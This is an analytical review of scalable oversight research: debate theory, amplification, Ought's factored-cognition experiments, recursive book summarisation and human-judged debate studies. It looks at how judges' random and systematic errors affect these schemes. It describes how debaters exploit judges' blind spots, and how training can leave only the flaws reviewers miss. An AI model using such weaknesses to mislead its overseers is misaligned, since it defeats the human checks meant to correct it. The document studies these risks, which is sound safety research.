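In the example, labellers made mistakes independently. But labellers in a hurry have only a few ways to save time, and many will choose the same ones. They might ask only about the first clause on the list, prefer the longer of two replies, or side with whichever debater spoke last. If 70% of labellers ask only about clause 14 of the lease, the majority will say that the tenant can leave without a penalty, however many labellers vote. A shared false belief about contracts would have the same effect.

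Errors also become shared when one person's work feeds into another's. Suppose one labeller chooses the subquestions and forgets clause 62 a tenth of the time, and nine others each combine the answers without error. When the clause is missing, all nine have the same incomplete record and reach the same wrong conclusion, so the scheme still fails 10% of the time. To benefit from redundancy, the developer would need to have the question divided more than once, and votes on how to divide a question are hard to count.

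So execution errors are easy to average away in RLHF, where each label stands alone, and much harder to remove from the interactive schemes Barnes had in mind. This is a good answer to the objection that redundancy makes careful execution unnecessary, but it doesn't show that misconceptions matter less. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight too.

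### What debate theory requires of the judge

A debate judge who sometimes makes mistakes can still provide a useful training signal. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much better a model scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The advantage of truth is the difference between the logarithms of these numbers, about 0.29. If the judge also accidentally recorded the opposite verdict a tenth of the time, the probabilities would become 0.74 and 0.58 and the advantage would shrink to 0.24, but the model would still score higher by arguing for the truth. A misconception that made the lie more credible than the truth would make the advantage negative, and training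 would teach the model to lie.

The theorems about debate assume much more about the judge. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a fixed algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and decides whether a statement is true. They proved that, with this judge, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.

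Counting prime numbers illustrates how debate works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of those are below 500,000, which together imply a number for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her number for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and whether that number is prime. But the proof assumes that the judge never gets a sum wrong, so the theorem doesn't cover judges who make random or systematic errors.

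Irving and his co-authors did not expect people to be like this. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. (Later experiments, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, account for judges' prior beliefs.) They suggested that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' ability limits debate in practice. If people fall below that threshold, developers could try taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, training judges, or changing their instructions. They cite evidence that people score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them towards knowledge and away from belief.

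Debate also has a rule that judges may find strange. A debater who makes two points and loses one should lose the debate, even if the other point was more convincing. The rule keeps debates short, because it lets the opponent answer one point and ignore the rest. Irving and colleagues thought it would be important to instruct judges explicitly about this rule. Judges who ignored it would err systematically, because they would tend to favour the debater with the most appealing point, and debaters would learn to supply one.

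A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of digits. In the debate, two programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one it had named in advance, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time. An error-prone judge can therefore be good enough. However, the judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, while the false claims it accepted in debate clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that prevented the honest program from pointing to blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

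#### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs to do little more work than it takes to solve the problem. The paper represents human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it works.

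In the simplest version of debate, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and a person judges that step. A single human judgement can settle an argument of any length, so one mistake can give the wrong result. This version doesn't allow for random errors. It also doesn't count systematic errors as errors, because it treats the human judge as an oracle and defines the right answer as whatever somebody would get by working through the whole argument with the oracle's help, even if the oracle has a misconception.

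A second version lets human answers vary at random. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning, excluding any with clear methodological flaws. When Alice excludes a study, she has to state the probability that a person would call it flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters. Raters' occasional mistakes do no harm, because they are part of the share Alice has to predict.

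For this to work, the answers have to be independent and the conclusion must not be too sensitive to them. Brown-Cohen et al. measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the probability of a "yes" to each question changes by at most *e*, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K* × *e*. The theorem starts from a procedure that reaches the right conclusion more than two thirds of the time, so to be sure of keeping it right more than half the time, *K* × *e* must be no more than one sixth. Slips can therefore shift each probability by 16 percentage points if *K* is 1, but by less than one point if *K* is 20. When every step matters, *K* can be as large as the number of steps.

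The protocol as written also requires a very large number of answers. Even with *K* = 1, the judge has to detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's estimate, and the formula calls for some 20 million answers to the disputed question. Presumably the constants were chosen to make the proof simple. Collecting more answers would only measure more precisely how many people share a misconception, without correcting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

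#### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out the whole argument is a lot of work. In recursive debate, the debaters repeatedly divide a claim and look closely at only a small part of it. This runs into the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime, and divides this into claims that it has no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor might take impossibly long. Bob therefore knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which.

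In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob responds with probabilities. Alice divides her claim into parts, Bob estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until a human answer settles the last one. If neither Alice nor Bob can find the flaw in Alice's argument, she can't reliably show that Bob's estimates are wrong, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

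This protocol requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts cause only small changes in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors consider this a natural requirement, because an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements is suspect. (A later revision changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.) Stability deals with inexact estimates by Bob, but the human answer at the end is a fixed yes or no that the theorem assumes is correct. The model has no random errors in that answer, and the paper leaves systematic ones to future work.

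Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, which guarantees that honesty wins on each question rather than only on average. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or unsupportive, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one at random. If she says that 50 of 99 do, a single bad paper would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In that case, the protocol lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

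Li and colleagues also treat human judgements as correct, but even rare mistakes by the judge can make an honest debater lose. Suppose Alice's claim takes three rounds of division, each with a one in four chance of exposing a lie. A debate then catches a false claim at least one time in 64. If Alice has to win every debate, 191 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability. But if the judge wrongly rules against her 1% of the time, an honest Alice wins all 191 only 15% of the time. With three independent judges voting on each final question, that rises to 94%. More judges or more debates will not help her if most judges share a false belief about a final question.

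### Irving's allowance for systematic error

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggested a way to relax the assumption that the oracle is right. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. He then lets Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, pick up to a fraction *ε* of the questions and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. Alice can win only if her argument still holds after these changes.

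In the lease example, suppose Alice falsely claims that the tenant can leave without a penalty, relying on most people's belief that earlier clauses outrank later ones. Bob can flag the questions about the order of clauses and rewrite their answers, so Alice would need an argument that doesn't depend on those answers. An honest Alice must meet the same requirement, so a true claim supported by only one fragile argument will lose.

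Irving proposes taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate, to keep Bob from picking his questions as he goes along. Cliff always starts from the same state when he decides which answers to reject, and the developer tests him on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. Irving concedes that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance.

A more serious problem is deciding which questions to count. People might get only 1% of ordinary questions wrong, but debaters trained to win may steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which people get wrong, much as the lies in the digit experiment clustered on 8 and 9. Developers can instead count errors among the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe these questions, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

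In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to measure *ε* when many of the questions have no known answers. He also worried that the questions relevant to one dispute might be a tiny fraction of all questions, in which case Bob could rewrite every answer that mattered. On measuring *ε*, Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate it from more accurate answers given by teams with more time and expertise. He said they could otherwise raise *ε* until debate stopped making progress on the task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second method sets *ε* by what is competitive, not by what is safe.

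Irving's proposal doesn't depend on why an answer is wrong, so it covers some failures to follow instructions. If labellers slip at random, the procedure has to use enough of them to average out the errors. If they share a shortcut that affects only a few questions, those questions count towards *ε* along with the misconceptions. But some instructions apply to every question. If judges are supposed to rule only on the narrow claim in front of them but instead vote for whichever side seems right overall, they could be wrong far more often than *ε* allows, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The better-resourced teams that Irving would use to estimate *ε* would also have to use their extra time as instructed. His proposal therefore still needs people who mostly follow instructions. It also gives a possible definition of Barnes's "minimum level", which is that labellers' shared errors fit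 within an *ε* that useful arguments can tolerate.

### Errors that remain when everyone complies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". Four researchers there, including Irving, question whether this is always possible. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research and then combine the results into an estimate of whether the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

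Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Dividing such a task may produce subtasks with the same problems. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether a new agent is scheming. Experts may well disagree about even this narrow question, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Existing protocols assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues still think that division helps if the subtasks are easier than the original task, but they don't know how often that is true.

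Training can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose reviewers notice 90 of every 100 flaws in a model's research and miss the other 10. If training penalises the flaws they notice, the model learns to avoid those, and eventually only the kinds they miss are left. The research then has fewer flaws, but the reviewers catch none of them, even though they are working just as carefully. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to affect AI research more than human research, because training optimises AI research more strongly for human approval.

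Reviewers can also make mistakes when they combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten papers all suggest that an agent is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. All ten would be misleading about six times in a million if these chances were independent, but 30% of the time if the papers all rested on the same doubtful assumption. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence, and reviewers' shared biases add to the correlation.

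Full compliance would not remove these errors. A reviewer told to judge how relevant an experiment is can read every page, apply every criterion and still judge wrongly, because the instruction doesn't contain the answer. Compliance might even help the model, since reviewers who all apply the same criteria consistently have more predictable blind spots. Treating the share of raters who agree as the correct answer, as doubly-efficient debate does, wouldn't help either, because here most of the experts may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues list better selection and training of judges, clearer interfaces and structured deliberation as ways to improve human judgement directly, but doubt these will be enough.

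## Experiments that divide a task among people

Amplification relies on people reaching sound conclusions about a large question while each works on a small part of it. Ought, a research organisation, calls this division of mental work factored cognition. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested a simple form of it, in which a group of people who had not read a set of film reviews judged whether claims about them were true. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained that the experiments involved people and no machine learning, and aimed to learn whether amplification, debate and similar approaches are viable.

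### Judges who each saw one step

For each trial, an expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with a handful of subclaims, each supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert picked quotes to undermine each step of the argument.

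Each judge saw only part of the argument, and none saw the review. Some read one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated, as a percentage, how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if every subclaim was. They also wrote down their reasons. At least four judges assessed each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

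Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, which had 207 steps and received 1,552 judgements in total. For comparison, it also asked people to judge the claim alone or with a single layer of quotes.

| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

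Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so even 69% is a modest result. That figure is also inflated, because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data and separately for each row, picking those that accepted the most true claims while keeping over 80% of the accepted claims true. Ought says the results don't show whether the second layer of argument helped. Some judges in the two-layer version also had more text to base their decisions on.

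Different judges often gave very different percentages for the same step, so the verdict depended heavily on how Ought combined them. The cut-offs that produced the 69% accuracy more or less gave the most sceptical judge a veto, since a step failed if any judge gave it less than about 23%. When Ought used the median judge instead, with a cut-off of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. One reason is that the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average was above 50% on most steps, even when the claim was false. Averaging preserves a bias that most judges share, so rejecting a false claim depended on a judge who disagreed with the others.

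A veto can also cause true claims to be rejected, however, because rejecting any one step rejects the whole argument, and arguments averaged about four steps. If every step of a true claim had the same independent chance of passing, the 10 acceptances out of 24 would correspond to a chance of about 81% per step. Adding judges under this rule would make matters worse, since each one might reject a sound step.

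Ought took the wide spread of judgements as a sign that the task was not clear enough. It had also changed the instructions slightly during the experiment in response to comments from the judges, though it doubted that this affected the results. It doesn't report giving any judge the same step twice, which would have helped to distinguish lapses of attention from lasting differences of opinion. The write-up doesn't describe how Ought chose or trained its judges, but it lists better instructions, more training and more practice with feedback among the remedies that Ought had not yet tried.

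There were so few judges that many assessed several steps of the same argument. This could spoil the experiment, because a judge who remembered an earlier step would know more than the design allowed. Ought avoided such assignments where it could, asked judges whether they had picked up any context, and discarded the answers of those who said yes. The experiment therefore relied partly on judges' honest self-reports to keep the steps isolated.

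### Where the wrong verdicts came from

The researchers also examined each wrong verdict under an intermediate rule, which passed a step if roughly three quarters of its judges put it above 50%. That rule accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The counts below are Ought's, and one verdict can have several causes. The last column matches the causes, as far as possible, to execution errors, difficulty errors and faults in the division itself.

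| Cause | False claims accepted (of 9) | True claims rejected (of 12) | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 | – | Execution or difficulty |
| A single step was too complex | 8 | – | Difficulty |
| The evidence was ambiguous, figurative or indirect | 3 | 6 | Division |
| The claim was not clearly true or false | 3 | 5 | Experts' error |
| The experts worded or supported the argument badly | 2 | 8 | Experts' error |

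Seven of the nine accepted falsehoods appear in both of the first two rows, so it is very hard to tell how much of the failure was due to carelessness. One of Ought's examples was the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic take on history. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. They never connected the excitement to the politics, and the judges didn't notice.

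The judges' instructions asked them to notice such gaps, so missing one could be called an execution error. But the gap is easy to miss even for somebody who reads every word, and nobody could point it out to the judges. The second expert could reply only with quotes from the review, and a quote can't explain that an argument skips a step. Ought's proposed remedies include both better training for judges and smaller steps, which reflects the same uncertainty about the cause.

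There is clearer evidence that dividing the task caused some of the errors. Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The clues to their age were scattered through a review that might run to 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. Ought describes cases like this as ones where the claim is more than 60% likely given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who weighs the quotes perfectly will still believe the claim, and more careful judges would, if anything, be wrong about it more consistently.

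Dividing the task also made true claims harder to support. A paragraph in one film review describes how a decent woman puts up with an old racist, a driver whose truck spews smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole reflects well on the film, but no single sentence does, so an argument made of a few short quotes could hardly convey that.

The people who built the arguments contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 wrong rejections, by writing subclaims that were too specific, defining claims poorly, or choosing quotes that didn't clearly support the point. They were Ought employees who understood the experiment's purpose, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Dividing a question well seems to be a skill of its own, and amplification requires labellers to do it. In 8 of the 21 wrong verdicts, the claim was arguably not as clearly true or false as the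 expert had said, so some of those verdicts may reflect a mistake in the answer key more than one by the judges.

Barnes gave Ought feedback on the write-up, so she knew of these results when she argued in 2022 that amplification needs people who follow instructions. The results fit her claim, but they don't show that instruction-following was the obstacle, because judges who followed every instruction would still have accepted the claim about high-school activists.

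### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used a divided task to train a model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They wanted summaries of whole books, mostly novels, from labellers who had not read them. A program cut an average book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens (a few hundred words) each, and the model, a version of GPT-3, summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This process repeated until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of joining.

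Labellers trained the model at each level by writing a summary or choosing the better of two. A labeller took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it, in total over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

Wu and colleagues managed their labellers carefully. They paid them by the hour rather than by the item, and gave new labellers fairly extensive training materials. A second labeller often wrote detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could reply. Labellers and researchers often talked over Slack.

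One result suggests that this worked. Labellers had to judge each summary relative to its length, by how well it used its words. This is unnatural, because a longer summary of the same passage contains more. Length had been a significant confounder in the earlier summarisation project whose methods Wu and colleagues adopted, but they found that it had an insignificant effect on quality in theirs. The two projects differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if labellers followed the instruction.

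#### How errors passed upwards

Another instruction did harm because labellers followed it. They had to judge each summary only against the text they were shown, which above the lowest level was other summaries, not the book.

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller one level up might then have to compare two summaries of the whole section, one with a marriage proposal and one with an invitation to dance. If she follows the rules, she will treat the proposal as accurate and the dance as invented, and so reward the mistake. She could correct it only by breaking the rules and using what she knows of the novel.

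Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original text, which they thought might reduce the accumulation of errors. They decided against it because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' task somewhat harder. The added difficulty for labellers is relevant to Barnes's argument. A scheme can tolerate more model errors if labellers look things up when a summary seems contradictory or confusing, but then it needs labellers who reliably do so.

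Wu and colleagues tested the model's full-book summaries on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

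The summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the final summary contains errors from every level below it. A detail from the text typically passes through four summaries, including the final one. As an invented example, if each summary garbled 5% of the details it kept, about 19% of the details in the final summary would be wrong, although a labeller at any one level would see only a 5% error rate. Most of these errors are the model's. Extra training on the lowest level generally led to better ratings one level up, which is consistent with errors carrying over from lower levels.

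#### What labellers' agreement measured

In the final evaluation, two labellers who had both read the whole book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better. This agreement doesn't show that people can supervise summaries of books they haven't read.

On the divided tasks, labellers agreed less when they found the input summaries less coherent, though Wu and colleagues don't say by how much. Developers often use agreement to find careless labellers, but that would be misleading here. Two careful people comparing summaries of a muddled text may well disagree, so a labeller assigned to the upper levels could look worse than an equally careful colleague who works on passages of the book itself.

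Wu and colleagues offer noisy comparisons of this kind as one explanation for a disappointing result. They trained some models only on the opening of each book, where the models summarised the first 10 to 13 passages and then combined those summaries into one. These models did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than its predecessor. The researchers may also not have tuned the largest models, or training may have spent too little time on the lowest level, where most of the summarising happens. They left the cause open.

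Some failures would have occurred even with perfect labellers and a perfect model. A detail in a detective story may seem trivial until the last chapter, by which time the summary of its passage has already left it out. A growing love or resentment may appear in dozens of hints, each too small to mention in a summary. Wu and colleagues say it is an open problem which tasks suit decomposition.

The program, not the labellers, divided every book, using a fixed rule. The project therefore tested only whether people can answer a question once they have the answers to its parts. Amplification also requires people to divide the question, and Ought's experiment suggests that this may be harder. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cite that experiment as their evidence from people when they warn that splitting a review into smaller checks introduces new sources of error.

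### Overseers that never fail, and overseers that fail on purpose

Neither Ought nor Wu and colleagues compared careful people with careless ones on the same task, so their experiments can't show how much carelessness a scheme tolerates. A simulation could show this more cheaply. A program would do the labeller's job of dividing questions and combining answers, and the researcher could set how often it fails.

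The 2018 amplification experiments used a program instead of a person as the overseer, and the program never failed. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the team had put off using an actual person because doing so "introduces complications". They assumed that a person given a piece of a task can identify clear smaller components. To defend a computer network, for instance, she might consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two interact.

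In one of the five toy problems, the model has to work out where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. For 40 shuffles, the program first queries the model for the item's position after 20. It then queries the model for the position of an item starting there after another 20, which gives the answer. The model learns to answer questions about 20 shuffles in the same way, from questions about 10. Each problem took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program.

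The program was an ideal labeller. It asked the right next question every time, and it returned a question mark instead of a guess whenever the model's answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. When the task was to find the shortest route through a network, for instance, it checked that the first stop the model proposed was next to the starting point. A person would have to remember to make this check thousands of times, even on days when the model is nearly always right.

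Even so, Christiano and colleagues report that accuracy was slightly lower at each further level of division, because a correct answer there requires several correct answers from the level below. The overseer was faultless, so all of these errors came from the model. The experiments therefore show that amplification can work despite a model's mistakes on problems of this kind, but they provide no evidence about whether people follow instructions.

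#### Möhn's project

In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, planned to add the faults missing from the 2018 system by making its overseer fail some of the time. He would then observe when amplification and distillation raise the failure rate and when they lower it. In distillation, the model learns to give the combined answer directly. Möhn wanted to know whether amplification always needs a separate mechanism for reliability, such as the votes Christiano had proposed. He also planned to convert the system from supervised learning to reinforcement learning and repeat the test.

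He trained only a very small model, on easy versions of the problems, and he said this yielded few insights. Some results merely confirmed that he had understood the code, and his mistakes and misunderstandings made others useless. The one result he found encouraging was that the model learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it.

The reverse happened in 2018, when the model was always less accurate than the combination of overseer and model that it imitated. The two results are compatible. Copying a faultless teacher imperfectly can only make a model less accurate. A model can also surpass a teacher that makes scattered mistakes, because training averages them out much as a majority vote would, without the developer having to pay for extra votes, though it wouldn't remove shortcuts that labellers share.

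Whether distillation can replace voting depends on how much more reliable the model becomes than its overseer. When each round combines ten decisions, as in Christiano's example, distillation has to cut the failure rate by a factor of ten to keep it steady. If it only halves the rate, a system that starts at 0.1% will reach about 11% after three rounds, even though the model is more reliable than its overseer each time. Möhn's encouraging result therefore doesn't rule out a system that becomes less reliable with each round.

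Measuring that factor at different overseer failure rates would have shown whether Barnes's "minimum level" is a real threshold, at least for toy problems. Möhn gave up alignment research before doing this and without reporting any results for reinforcement learning. He recounts in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, posted in March 2020, that Christiano paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020.

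## Experiments in which people judge debates or work with a model

Between 2022 and 2024, several teams had people judge debates over the same kind of reading questions, and their results conflicted. Arguments did not help crowdworkers and freelancers, but did help members of a university debating team and a group of judges trained for the purpose. The experiments also differed in what the judges could read, who was arguing, and what the researchers compared debate with, so the results don't establish Barnes's conclusion that such schemes need people who carry out the task carefully.

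The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. The researchers chose questions that people with unlimited time nearly always get right and people who can only skim often get wrong. In each debate experiment, the judge chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

### Readers who gained nothing from arguments

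Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story, using at most 500 characters and one to three supporting quotes. Then 194 workers on Mechanical Turk picked an answer, with up to 90 seconds to search the story. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotes, or the story with both the quotes and the arguments.

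The paper reports accuracy for three groups of questions, and in all three, workers did best with the story and quotes but no arguments. In one group, which made up about half the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes added, and 71.7% with both the quotes and the arguments added.

Parrish and colleagues screened their crowdworkers, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for their result. Applicants needed a 98% approval rating over at least 5,000 earlier tasks, and 249 of the 400 who took a short reading test passed it. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each right answer, which discouraged guessing. About a tenth of the questions were traps. In the rounds with quotes or arguments, for instance, the wrong answer in a trap came with material from a different question, so anyone making an honest attempt should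 have seen through it. The median worker got 88.9% of the traps right, and the researchers barred the 6.2% of workers who did badly on them.

A rough estimate from these figures suggests that inattention could have hidden a small benefit from the arguments but not a large one. If the median worker failed traps only by guessing blindly, they must have guessed on about 22% of them. Guessing at the same rate on ordinary questions would shrink a true gain of ten percentage points to about eight.

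A follow-up survey supports the same conclusion. Of the 91 workers who replied, 51 said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them as misleading. Workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them, so making everybody read them would probably not have helped much. Workers who ignored the arguments were not disobeying instructions, because the task was to find the right answer using anything on the screen.

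#### Better judges and more time

The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, which may have made them less useful. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a counter-argument on each side. They also chose their judges more strictly, hiring 32 of 144 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork and keeping the 16 who were most accurate in a pilot. Each judge had five minutes per judgement instead of 90 seconds.

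Judges could also abstain. Under the first bonus scheme, abstaining gave them a higher expected bonus unless they were at least 60% sure of their answer. Under the second, the threshold was 75%. The figures below are for the judges' second answer to each question, after they had seen any counter-arguments.

| Bonus scheme | What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
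| Abstain below 60% | Quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60% | Quotes, arguments, counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotes, arguments, counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When abstentions are excluded, the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy under either scheme. Selecting the better half of the judges and giving them more than three times as much time was therefore not enough to make debate useful here.

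Judges rarely abstained under the first scheme, partly because of a problem with the instructions. When Parrish and colleagues asked them about it, some said they disliked looking indecisive, and others thought they were supposed to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers then changed the bonuses, told the judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to drop anyone for abstaining often. Abstentions rose to about 20% and wrong answers fell, whether or not the judges saw arguments. The judges could evidently do what the researchers wanted once they understood it and had a reason to. But because the bonuses and the explanation changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

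The writers also seem to have followed instructions. In a sample of four stories, 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly replied to the argument the writer had been told to attack.

### Practised judges and trained judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports a much more favourable result from New York University in 2023. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates on the university's debating team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. They took turns as debaters and judges over several months. The judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, but a leaderboard ranked them by how much probability they gave to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. They learned the right answer after every debate.

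The judge saw only the quotes from the story that the debaters chose to reveal, but could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer picked at random and is therefore wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty.

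The judges' skill varied a lot. The two best got all 36 of their debates right, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time.

The researchers read every debate between human debaters that the judge got wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per debate. The judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of these debates and misread the question in 17%. These two figures are the best available for execution errors by debate judges. But the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates.

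The percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates, so judges missed a clear argument in about nine of the debates. If full attention had corrected all nine verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. That probably overstates the gain, because several of those debates may have had other faults too, and an argument looks clearer to a researcher who knows the answer. Judges also missed clear arguments in about five of the 96 consultancies, so full attention would have raised accuracy there from 74% to at most 79%. The missed arguments affected about 6% of debates and 5% of consultancies. The counts are very small, but they give no sign that careless judging harms debate much more than it harms consultancy, which is a simpler scheme.

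In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The software could prevent this lapse by requiring a second round, without the need for better judges.

#### Judges chosen without an answer key

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. They recruited 30 people as judges through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, trained them, and kept 21 after a test phase. They selected for agreement with other judges and well-explained verdicts, not for accuracy. This is more realistic than selecting for accuracy, because a developer who needs oversight often has no answer key, but a test of agreement doesn't screen out people who share a mistake.

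The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions, and another model selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Software marked each quote that appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only those quotes. In the main test, each judge received 47 questions over four weeks and got no feedback on the answers.

These judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Their confidence also matched their accuracy fairly well. When the researchers kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

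The selection of judges can't by itself explain why debate beat consultancy by ten points, because the same pool worked on both, though the difference might not have appeared without it. But when Khan and colleagues read the explanations for wrong verdicts in debates, they found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotes. They concluded that the debaters, rather than the judges, limited accuracy.

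### What else changed between the experiments

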